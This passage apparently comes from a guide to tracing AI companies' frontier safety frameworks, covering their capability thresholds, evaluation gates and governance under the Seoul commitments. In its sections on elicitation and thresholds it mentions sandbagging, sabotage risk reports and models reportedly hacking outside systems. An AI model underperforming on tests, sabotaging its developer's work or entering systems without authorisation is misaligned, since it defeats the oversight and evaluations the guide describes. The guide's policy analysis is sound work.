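When a policy is late, it is best to record separate dates for the first draft, the first final version and the current version. xAI had a draft around the February 2025 deadline and a final policy six months later, on 20 August 2025. It would therefore be inaccurate to list xAI in February as either having published a final policy or having said nothing.

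Older pages on "responsible AI" need closer checking. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks. A policy written before the Seoul commitments can still count as a response to them, as Anthropic's did. A tracer should look for a named severe risk, a threshold and a description of what the company does when a model reaches that threshold. A sincere page about fairness, privacy and staff training may contain none of these.

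Some of the twelve that METR did count are borderline. Cohere's policy is mainly about malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve, with Cohere, Naver and Nvidia the exceptions. This does not quite prove that the three broke their promise, because the Seoul text also allows thresholds based on risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which a model is used. But a stricter reader could count nine of the twenty instead of twelve.

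In the rest of METR's comparison, all twelve policies include measures to prevent misuse after deployment, some form of accountability and a process for updates. All except Naver's cover protecting model weights from theft. Nine set out when or how often the company will run evaluations. Only seven say the company intends to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, and without this a test can make a dangerous model look weak. Six companies' policies include all nine elements METR looked for: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Including an element is a low bar, since the median policy would score only about 18 per cent in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

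### Companies shaped the declaration too

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, and OpenAI followed in December. When the sixteen companies signed in Seoul in May 2024, some of them already had the kind of policy they were promising to publish. According to a news report carried by Nordot at the time, signatories would publish frameworks "if they have not done so already".

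On the day the Seoul commitments were signed, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, wrote in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* that "Basically the companies commit to make responsible scaling policies". "Responsible scaling policy" is Anthropic's name for its own policy, and paragraph IV of the commitments closely resembles the pause pledge in that policy's first version. So in part, governments and companies took what a few developers already did and asked the rest to do it too.

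The Seoul commitments later influenced the companies in turn. Those without a policy now had a deadline and several examples to copy. Even OpenAI, which already had a policy, cited the commitments when it announced a revision. Legislators then took up the idea, and California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework.

Because of this circular history, a resemblance between a policy and a declaration is weak evidence of cause. Mistakes about dates can make that evidence seem stronger than it is. According to the Australian government's summary of the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), twelve companies published their frameworks in 2025. A reader relying on this would date every policy after Seoul and could credit the declaration with all twelve. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023 and only updated them in 2025.

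### Four tests of cause

All four tests address what the company would have done if nobody had signed the declaration. They can't settle this, but they can rule out some explanations for the policy and make others more likely.

1. **Order in time.** A policy that a company published before a declaration cannot be a result of it. A policy that came afterwards might be, especially if it appeared close to a deadline in the text.
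2. **Borrowed wording.** The tracer looks for a phrase or requirement that is in the declaration, is missing from the company's earlier documents, and then turns up in the new policy. Competitors' policies need checking as well, because the company may have taken the phrase from one of them.
3. **Similar firms that did not sign.** If comparable companies outside the declaration published similar policies at the same time, the signature probably made little difference.
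4. **Rival causes.** An incident, a demand from customers or a new law may explain the policy as well as the declaration does, or better.

Across the whole group of companies, timing is the best evidence that the Seoul commitments had an effect. METR's comparison covered three policies in August 2024, twelve in March 2025, and the same twelve in December 2025. If the companies had all been writing policies for their own reasons, some would probably have published after the deadline, but no new signatory did between March and December. The deadline therefore seems to have mattered, although for some companies it may only have brought forward a policy that was coming anyway.

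Tracing a policy's wording often leads to a competitor's policy. Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" is very close to Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". Microsoft rates a model's capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, and OpenAI's first framework also had a scale from low to critical. Neither set of terms is in the Seoul text. Amazon and Microsoft may well have published their policies because of Seoul, but they seem to have learned how to write them from companies that already had one. Seven policies also include the intention to draw out a model's full abilities in tests, which probably spread between companies too, since Seoul does not mention it.

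The comparison with non-signatories is the hardest to make, because nearly every large American developer signed. China offers a small comparison, and there, knowing whether a developer signed has been almost no help in predicting whether it would publish a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign and had no framework by June 2026, but the three Chinese companies that signed had none either when last checked. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that did not sign, has a frontier risk framework and reports on how it applies it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), published in February, is version 1.5 of the laboratory's risk analysis.

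Companies that sign may also differ from those that don't. A developer that already has a safety team and a half-written policy needs little extra work to publish one, so it may be more likely to sign a declaration promising to do so. A gap between signatories and non-signatories would therefore overstate the effect of signing.

Of the rival explanations for a company's safety policy, customer demand has the least public evidence. A bank that buys AI services might ask for a policy, and the supplier might write one without saying why. Customer demand can also discourage strict policies. Mistral advertises that its model will do legitimate security work that leading closed models refuse, and a company that advertises this has a commercial reason to be wary of publishing strict limits on cyber capabilities.

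### An early publisher: OpenAI

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework five months before the Seoul commitments, so they did not cause it. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed the month before the framework was published, may have caused it. OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that it published the framework "following the Bletchley summit", but "following" could mean "because of" or "after". A few weeks is a short time to write such a policy from scratch, so Bletchley more likely affected when OpenAI published the framework than whether it did.

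The wording does not attribute the first version to Seoul either. OpenAI described the framework's four risk areas (cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats) as "aligning with our commitments from Bletchley and Seoul". OpenAI had chosen these areas itself, and because the Seoul commitments do not specify which risks a framework must cover, almost any serious list would have aligned with them. Two months later, the second version no longer included persuasion among its tracked categories.

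Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks in 2023, when no company had signed a promise to publish one. This is probably the strongest evidence that a frontier developer could adopt such a policy without a declaration asking for it.

Several other causes were also possible. METR had proposed the idea, and a direct competitor had just acted on it. OpenAI had also signed the White House pledge of July 2023, and a company that has promised to test its models needs a plan for acting on the results. No public evidence shows how much each of these mattered.

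The evidence for Seoul's influence is stronger for the second version. In February 2025, OpenAI announced an update "in keeping with our commitment to the Seoul Framework" and referred to the requirement in paragraph VI to keep reviewing internal governance. It published the new version in April, so the timing also fits. But OpenAI wrote the February post for a summit where it wanted to look like a company that keeps its promises, and it would surely have revised a framework from 2023 at some point anyway. Seoul did not cause OpenAI to create its policy, but it may have contributed a little to the revision.

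### A late publisher: xAI

The timing suggests that the Seoul commitments prompted xAI's policy. xAI signed them in May 2024 and was not among the three developers in METR's comparison that August. By the March after the deadline for a finished policy, it had published a draft. xAI was probably responding to the deadline, because it released the policy unfinished around that date and no law in California or the EU yet required one.

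The final version is harder to attribute. It came out in August 2025, the month in which the EU's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began to apply. xAI also signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting those duties. Seoul alone doesn't obviously explain why the final text took another six months and appeared that month. EU law is at least as good an explanation as a deadline that xAI had already missed, though the timing doesn't prove that the law was the cause.

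The policy's wording does not show whether it came from the Seoul text or the EU code. xAI's policy relies on numerical thresholds much more than most of the others do, with Magic's the main exception. This fits the Seoul text, under which "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but it fits the EU code equally well, because risk levels under the code should be measurable. The numbers could also reflect how xAI's engineers like to work.

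Comparison with other firms helps only a little, because there is no obvious American developer of similar size that stayed out of the Seoul commitments to show what xAI would have done without them. Mistral signed the same commitments on the same day and also signed the EU code, but it had published no framework by June 2026. Signing both was not enough to make a company publish, so something inside xAI must also have contributed.

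The draft is the best candidate for an effect of Seoul, and the final policy probably had at least two causes. Later versions are even weaker evidence. The Future of Life Institute noted that xAI and the four other framework publishers it grades were updating their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Anyone tracing the Seoul promise's effect on xAI should therefore start with the draft and prioritize saving a copy of it.

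## Following a risk threshold into an evaluation gate

The Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but someone still has to decide whether a particular model has reached one and what happens next. A tracer who has saved the right version of the policy can work out most of how this evaluation gate is supposed to operate, including the point at which a bad result would stop work.

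### From a threat to a signature

The gate in the Preparedness Framework is the easiest to follow, because OpenAI describes each step separately. For biology, the steps are:

1. The threat model is a plausible route to severe harm. Here, someone with basic scientific training uses an AI model to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI tracks a risk in this way only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the company can measure it. Nuclear weapons are not on the tracked list, partly because so much of the expertise is classified.
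2. The capability threshold turns the threat into a level of ability. A model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021.
3. The tests measure something close to that ability, since OpenAI can't ask novices to build weapons. They cover five stages, from the first idea to release of the agent, and include questions on fixing laboratory procedures that go wrong. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance.
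4. Elicitation is the effort to draw out everything the model can do. Testers use the most capable settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also try training the model further.
5. Judgement comes next. Staff put the results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group decides that the model has crossed the threshold, that it hasn't, or that a slower study is necessary, such as a laboratory trial.
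6. If the model has crossed the threshold, a second report covers the safeguards: how the harm could still happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards insufficient.
7. OpenAI's leadership then signs off on the recommendation or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

A model that reaches the High threshold can still go on sale once its safeguards are good enough. A threshold for "intolerable" risk therefore works in practice as a threshold for extra safeguards, which is consistent with the Seoul qualifier "unless adequately mitigated". Only the Critical threshold triggers the framework's temporary halt to development.

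The people in step 5 don't have to follow the score from step 3. OpenAI describes the determination as a holistic judgement on all the evidence, including how good the tests were. A tracer who finds that a model was released with a score above the bar therefore has reason to ask the company why, and the company may have a good answer.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking its best answer from several attempts. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better methods. It also plans for "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in a test than in real use. If testers can't overcome it, they should assume a cautious upper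 estimate of what the model can do.

Step 6 depends partly on competitors. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, publicly disclose the change and remain more protective than the other company. The same model with the same test results could therefore face weaker requirements a year later.

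Anthropic's gate is looser. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs each threshold with the company's own plans and with more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. The firmest rule on stopping applies when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past its AI-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In other circumstances it would "strongly consider" a pause.

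At Google DeepMind, the gate is a safety case review, a detailed analysis of how the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level. According to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), the company conducts one before externally launching a model that has reached a relevant critical capability level.

### The thresholds now in force

The table uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, and version 2 of OpenAI's. OpenAI was still applying version 2's Critical threshold in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* placed the Astra model at that level for cyber. Google DeepMind's biology wording is from version 3.0 of its policy, as METR quoted it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists version 3.1, from April 2026, as the successor, and readers who need the exact wording can check it there.

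| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Google DeepMind, critical capability level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons of catastrophic potential. Higher: replaces the scarce experts needed to develop novel ones | Meaningfully helps novices create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
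| Cyber | No threshold | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks from a general goal | A level for misuse in cyberattacks |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed | Like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Could speed up AI research to potentially destabilising levels |

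Anthropic's lower biology threshold is nearly the same as OpenAI's High threshold, but their higher thresholds differ. OpenAI would class a model as Critical if it could run a robotic laboratory and make a known, regulated pathogen without human help. Under Anthropic's policy, the same model might reach only the lower threshold, because the higher one covers novel weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Google DeepMind's level requires an estimate of expected harm as well as ability, and two careful teams could easily disagree about the expected harm.

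The definition of a threshold also includes a baseline for comparison, which is easier to miss. OpenAI measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's higher biology threshold uses a hypothetical world where the best AI models are those of 2023. If companies compared each new model with last month's, every step would look small and models might never cross a threshold.

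The table in Anthropic's policy has no row for cyberattacks, so anyone tracing the Seoul promise on thresholds for that risk has to look in the company's system cards and its separate compliance framework. Anthropic may still run cyber tests, and it says the policy does not cover every risk it considers important.

The AI-research thresholds differ most in how much acceleration they require. Anthropic's requires progress to double in speed. Its policy gives the example of a year that would normally bring a ninefold gain in the combined effect of computing power and better algorithms, and would bring an 81-fold gain at double speed. OpenAI's Critical level requires about a fivefold speed-up, so a company could be far below it even after passing Anthropic's threshold by a wide margin. The row of OpenAI's framework for models that reach High for self-improvement requires only stricter security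 and does not restrict their release.

Most of these definitions use words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" without a number. Anthropic concedes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and that developers may differ a lot on what makes a good risk assessment. A decent argument for leaving the numbers out is that a description of real-world harm still applies after a particular test has become too easy, while a fixed score may not. But without a number, the company can wait until it has seen the result to decide what counts as crossing the threshold.

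In April 2026, Google DeepMind tried to get earlier warnings by adding "tracked capability levels" for less extreme risks in some domains. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger a proportionate assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. That may help with the vagueness a little, since staff have to start recording evidence while the model is still clearly below the critical level.

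### An invented example: 18 passes out of 40

Even a numerical threshold can leave the decision open. In an invented example, a company decides in advance that a model may have reached its biology threshold if it solves at least 50 per cent of 40 laboratory problems. The model solves 18, or 45 per cent, and so appears to be below the threshold.

However, forty problems are a small sample of those the company could have set. Using the Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's true pass rate runs from about 31 to 60 per cent. The bar is inside that range, so the test can't show whether the true pass rate is above or below it. Any result from 14 to 26 passes would be similarly inconclusive. The company would need about 400 problems, written and checked by experts, for a score of 45 per cent to be clearly below the bar.

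Someone therefore has to choose between two defensible rules for interpreting the 18 passes. If the company goes by the score, the model is below the threshold and needs no extra safeguards. But if the company must be able to rule out that the model has reached the threshold, the model counts as over it and needs them.

OpenAI has sometimes used the cautious rule. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, reports that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI presents this as an example of caution, so a reader shouldn't take it as a promise to do the same every time. A tracer should check whether the company chose its rule before or after it had the score.

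The interval covers only the uncertainty from which problems happened to be in the set. If the staff gave the model better tools a week later and it passed 23 of the 40 problems, its score would be 57.5 per cent, above the bar, although the model itself hadn't changed. The interval for that score, about 42 to 71 per cent, would still include the bar. And if the problems are a poor stand-in for making a weapon, using 400 of them would make the score more precise but no better as a measure of that ability.

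### When the tests become too easy

Tests also stop being useful as models improve. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that one OpenAI model scored 27 per cent in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model breaks into practice systems to find hidden text. By November, a newer model scored 76 per cent. Another rise half that size would bring the score to about 100 per cent, and the test could no longer measure further improvement.

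A low score on such a test is good evidence that a model is not dangerous in that respect, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it is dangerous, because real targets are harder and have people defending them. OpenAI similarly says that some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't establish that it has. Once every new model scores high, the test no longer rules anything out, and the company has to find harder tests, run slow studies with experts or rely more on judgement.

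In February 2026, Anthropic said it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI-research threshold then in force, but that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Instead of relying on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work. This was sensible and more than the policy required, since the model had not officially crossed the threshold. Its statement also means that the company was already making the decision largely on judgement nine months before it announced that a later version of the threshold had been met.

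A model can also reach the highest threshold level a company has defined. OpenAI has no cyber level above Critical, so its framework cannot distinguish Astra from a much more dangerous successor. The EU's code of practice, in the passage that METR quotes, requires at least one risk tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI's top cyber tier under its legal framework has almost the same wording as Critical, so the company seems to need a new tier.

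### Biology: the lower threshold reached, the higher one not

In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached its lower biology threshold, which covers non-novel weapons. Two months later, Anthropic judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold for novel weapons.

"Treated as having reached" is more careful than "reached" because a company can say it without proof that the model would help a real attacker. OpenAI did something similar in 2025. It warned in June that its models were approaching the High level for biology, and in July it released ChatGPT Agent with that rating, according to Axios. The threshold did not prevent a release in either case. Under Anthropic's policy, a model at the lower threshold needs safeguards that include classifiers (separate systems that screen for dangerous requests),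 controlled exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and protection of the weights against theft.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomized trial that is directly relevant to whether the lower threshold is in the right place. In the trial, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

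This result doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's determination, which is about significant help to people with only basic training. The trial tested models more than a year older than Opus 5.5, and AI has improved a great deal since. A trial of 153 people can also miss a modest effect, so the result doesn't show that the models gave no help. When a weapon could kill thousands, a company might reasonably add safeguards well before anyone can demonstrate an effect in a laboratory.

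The trial should still make readers wary of written tests. A model can explain a procedure well while the person at the bench contaminates the sample. Trials like this one match the wording of the threshold much more closely than a set of questions does, because they measure what novices manage to do. But they are slow. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 on models from mid-2025, and a company that releases a new model every few months can't wait that long for each one. It will usually have weaker evidence about the model it wants to release than about an older one.

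The higher threshold has no comparable experiment, and it is hard to see how anyone could safely run one. Testers would have to find out whether a well-funded team could design and deploy a novel weapon if the model replaced one of a few hundred leading specialists. Instead, they rely on partial tasks and expert opinion. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. His doubt seems right, because partial tasks are best at showing gradual improvement.

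The Mythos decision had smaller consequences than the word "threshold" suggests. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic's own plan was to extend protections at least as strong as the existing ones to more kinds of use, and to work with policymakers on detecting and responding to the most likely threats. Much stronger security against well-resourced attackers is in the industry-wide column, which Anthropic has not promised to follow on its own.

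### AI research: a threshold met on a forecast

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires that Anthropic "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, and that automated research, rather than more staff or chips, plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. The normal rate is the fastest progress that Anthropic saw sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed significantly to its research.

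On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. It based the finding on how fast it was progressing overall and on what it expected of future models, not on anything it had seen current models do. The statement is in its amended S-1, the document a company files with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Five days earlier, METR had published its own estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up.

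No test score could have produced this result. The first route to the threshold depends on what a model can do, but the second depends on how fast a whole company is moving, and in this case on how fast it will move. The gate therefore has a single step, which is a forecast. Because there are no tasks or elicitation to inspect, a reader can examine only the forecast and the reasons for it.

A forecast lets a company act before progress speeds up. If it waited to observe double the progress, it would learn of it only after months of faster progress, when its safeguards might already be out of date. OpenAI's "lagging indicator" for Critical self-improvement has this weakness, since the speed-up must last several months before it counts, although the framework also has a leading indicator. But outsiders can't check a forecast against a result, and the company largely chooses when to announce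 it. Where the statement was published may also have mattered, because a company has a legal reason to mention serious risks early in a document for investors. That makes the statement harder to credit to a safety policy alone, let alone to Seoul, though it doesn't make it wrong.

The policy attaches several plans to this threshold, none of which is a halt: ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development that the company searches for signs of trouble, and systematic checks of how its models behave. The policy also requires an external review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information important for judging the risk. A model is highly capable if it crosses the AI-research threshold. But Anthropic said that its finding did not rest on current models, so it could argue that no existing model has crossed the threshold. A tracer should check which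 models, if any, Anthropic counts as highly capable in the next risk report, due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last one.

### When each test happens, and whether internal use counts

A gate before public release does little about risks that start earlier. Someone could steal a model during training, and the company's staff may give it access to sensitive systems months before customers see it. The three policies cover the period before release unevenly.

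| Company | Public release | Development and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publishes a risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model | Publishes one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research |
| OpenAI | Runs automated tests before release on every frontier model it plans to release | Covers internal agents that substantially advance the frontier; tests during development if it forecasts severe risk |
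| Google DeepMind | Reviews the safety case before launch if the model has reached a relevant critical level | Extends the review to large-scale internal deployment, for advanced AI-research levels |

The deadlines in Anthropic's policy are mostly for publishing an analysis. Staff may well have tested an internal model before using it, but the 30 days start only when the company decides that the model poses a significantly greater risk, which could be after staff have begun using it. Risk reports must also discuss whether past decisions to deploy such models internally still appear reasonable. This is useful for accountability, but it can't prevent the deployments under review.

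The biology thresholds have the weakest link to internal use. At Google DeepMind, a model that reached a critical level for biology would face a safety case review before launch, but Flynn and colleagues extended the review to internal deployment only for models that reach a critical level for AI research. OpenAI requires safeguards against biological misuse before external deployment, and security controls earlier. For cyber, a model at High also needs safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. This makes some sense, because employees are less likely than strangers to want a biological weapon, while a model with hacking skills could cause trouble inside the company on its own.

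Tests have come after use had started. OpenAI was already working with Astra internally when it issued its warning in August 2026, and it then paused the parts of that work that did not meet stricter security rules. The same month, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not previously covered all training and other runs in which models used tools.

Testers have to run a model to find out what it can do, and abilities can appear during training. Anthropic's first policy tried to address this with a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin meant to ensure that testers had warning before a growing model reached a threshold. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It relied on rough predictions instead.

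OpenAI now wants an earlier gate. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework for the practice. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with alignment tests and close monitoring at the internal stage.

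To find out whether a gate came in time, a tracer needs the dates of the model's first internal use, the relevant test and the sign-off. System cards often give the test results but not the date of first internal use, so the tracer may need to ask the company for it. If staff had been using the model widely for two months before the test, the gate could still have stopped the public release, but it came too late to prevent the risk from that internal use.

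## Checking who has the authority, staff and reporting lines

An evaluation gate works only if someone has the authority to stop a model from proceeding, and enough staff and time to judge whether they should. In paragraph VI of the Seoul commitments, companies promised to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to the work. Companies usually publish the roles, and often some of the powers that go with them, but hardly ever how many people do the work or how much computing power they get.

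The search starts with the governance pages of a safety framework, which are usually near the back. The verb attached to each person or body matters, because "recommends", "approves" and "oversees" describe very different amounts of power. A committee that oversees a decision might be able to veto it, or might only get a summary a month later. The next step is to look for names, since a post with no known holder could be vacant.

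### Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

The table compares four companies bound by the Seoul commitments. The entries for Google DeepMind and Microsoft describe their February 2025 frameworks, so anyone relying on them should check the current versions.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | What the board does | How staff report a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff experts who draft the risk report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Hears afterwards; must approve in one special case | A dedicated channel, anonymous if they wish |
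| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | A committee oversees decisions; the board can reverse them | A general policy on raising concerns |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the response plan or safety case | Internal councils | No stated part | Company-wide channels |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates | General oversight | Company-wide channels, anonymous if they wish |

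At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report after colleagues have criticised the draft. They share the decision only afterwards with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects a majority of the board. The board could still intervene, as any board can, but the model may already be in use.

Anthropic makes one exception, requiring both the board and the trust to approve the report if the argument that other developers' models create much of the risk anyway played a "major role" in a decision to go ahead. The extra approval is sensible because a company under commercial pressure would find that argument very tempting. But Anthropic has not specified who judges whether the argument played a major role. If the chief executive and the officer do, they decide for themselves when they need approval from the board and the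 trust.

The officer's other duties include proposing changes to the policy, interpreting it, reviewing major contracts and making sure the work has enough resources. Giving one person these duties satisfies the Seoul promise to assign responsibility, but it also means that the person who approves a model helps decide what the approval rules mean. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Colleagues can't easily ignore a co-founder, but he also has a large financial stake in the company's success.

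OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Its Safety Advisory Group only advises, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves final decisions to the company's leadership. The leadership also controls the money for carrying out the framework.

The board committee that oversees these decisions looks fairly strong on paper. *OpenAI independent safety board stop model releases*, by Peters, reported in September 2024 OpenAI's announcement that the committee could delay a launch over safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, was no longer a member. The advisory group's members are harder to identify. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* noted in April 2025 that OpenAI had not named them in its new framework, although a spokesperson named the group's leader. Outsiders therefore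 can't check whether members of the group also run the products they assess.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware placed a further obligation on OpenAI's directors, independently of any declaration. They obtained 20 concessions before they let OpenAI restructure as a public benefit corporation. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, one concession requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. If the board ever stops a release on those grounds, the decision should be attributed more to the attorneys general than to what was agreed in Seoul.

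Google DeepMind leaves the decision to internal councils. Its February 2025 framework lists three, including an AGI Safety Council that also reviews how the company carries out the framework. But the list follows the words "such as", so Google has not promised that any particular council will review a given model.

Microsoft's staff send their test results to the responsible executives with a recommendation. The staff have to argue that safeguards have reduced the model's risk to medium or lower, and that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Because the executives can delegate the decision, a tracer should ask who signed off on the model. Microsoft also puts the framework under its ordinary internal audit and board oversight, which some AI developers don't have, although auditors who usually check accounts may not be much help in assessing a biology test.

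### How staff can report a breach

Outsiders can rarely prove that a company has broken its own rules unless an employee tells someone. Anthropic's RSP (Responsible Scaling Policy) Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy lets staff report a possible breach anonymously or under their own names. They can choose among recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

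Anthropic promises to investigate each report of a breach promptly, document what it finds and protect the person who made the report from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on these reports, including those Anthropic could not substantiate, and must hear promptly about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which stop people from criticising a former employer, in a way that could keep them from raising safety concerns in public.

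In March 2026, Anthropic published an update it had released internally the month before. The update added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Asking informally is useful because someone who notices a skipped test may not know whether the policy required it.

The main gap is that the policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, pointed out that an earlier version was not a complete whistleblowing policy, since Anthropic handled other misconduct under policies it had not published. A worker who thought the company had broken the Paris promise on shutdown mechanisms, for example, could use the channel only if the same conduct also broke the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI also thought that outside research partners and evaluation organisations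 could use the channel, which would help because they may notice things that employees have got used to.

A written protection is hard to judge until someone relies on it. In October 2026, OpenAI defended its dismissal of safety researchers over an alleged breach of trust. The researchers said their dismissal would make other safety workers afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI may have had a good reason, but other employees can't easily tell, and some will probably be more careful about what they report. If internal complaints fell afterwards, that would be poor evidence that OpenAI had fewer problems.

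A complaint can also reach the right people and change nothing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. It therefore helps to check what the recipient must do with a warning, and by when. Anthropic's "promptly" is better than no mention of timing, but it does not set a deadline.

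### Two declarations against one company's structure

The White House Accord of September 2026 is the most detailed of the declarations on internal structure. The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also make sure that models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
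2. An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work and that somebody fixes the problems they find. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) describes this team as "empowered".
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

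This resembles the way banks organise risk management, with one group running the controls, another checking them and auditors checking both, so that nobody assesses their own work. It depends on the checkers being able to slow things down. The accord's signatories did not specify what "empowered" means, so the term might cover a team that can only write memos.

In the Paris Declaration, developers make a looser promise on governance, only recognising the importance of reporting lines that protect internal researchers. Policy makers commit more firmly to offering secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers who raise concerns about systemic risks. If Canada or France has no such channel a year from now, its government, not Anthropic or Mistral, will have failed to meet the commitment.

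Anthropic signed both texts and has published a lot about its structure, so it is a good company to map. The table uses version 3.4 of its policy.

| Promise | Anthropic's published arrangement | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accord: internal controls | Risk reports describe monitoring and safeguards for each model they cover | No threshold for cyberattacks in the policy |
| Accord: internal checking team | Regular internal reviews; colleagues criticise draft risk reports | No named team and no stated power to stop work |
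| Accord: outside auditor | A third party reviews compliance about once a year | The review covers procedure, not whether the controls work |
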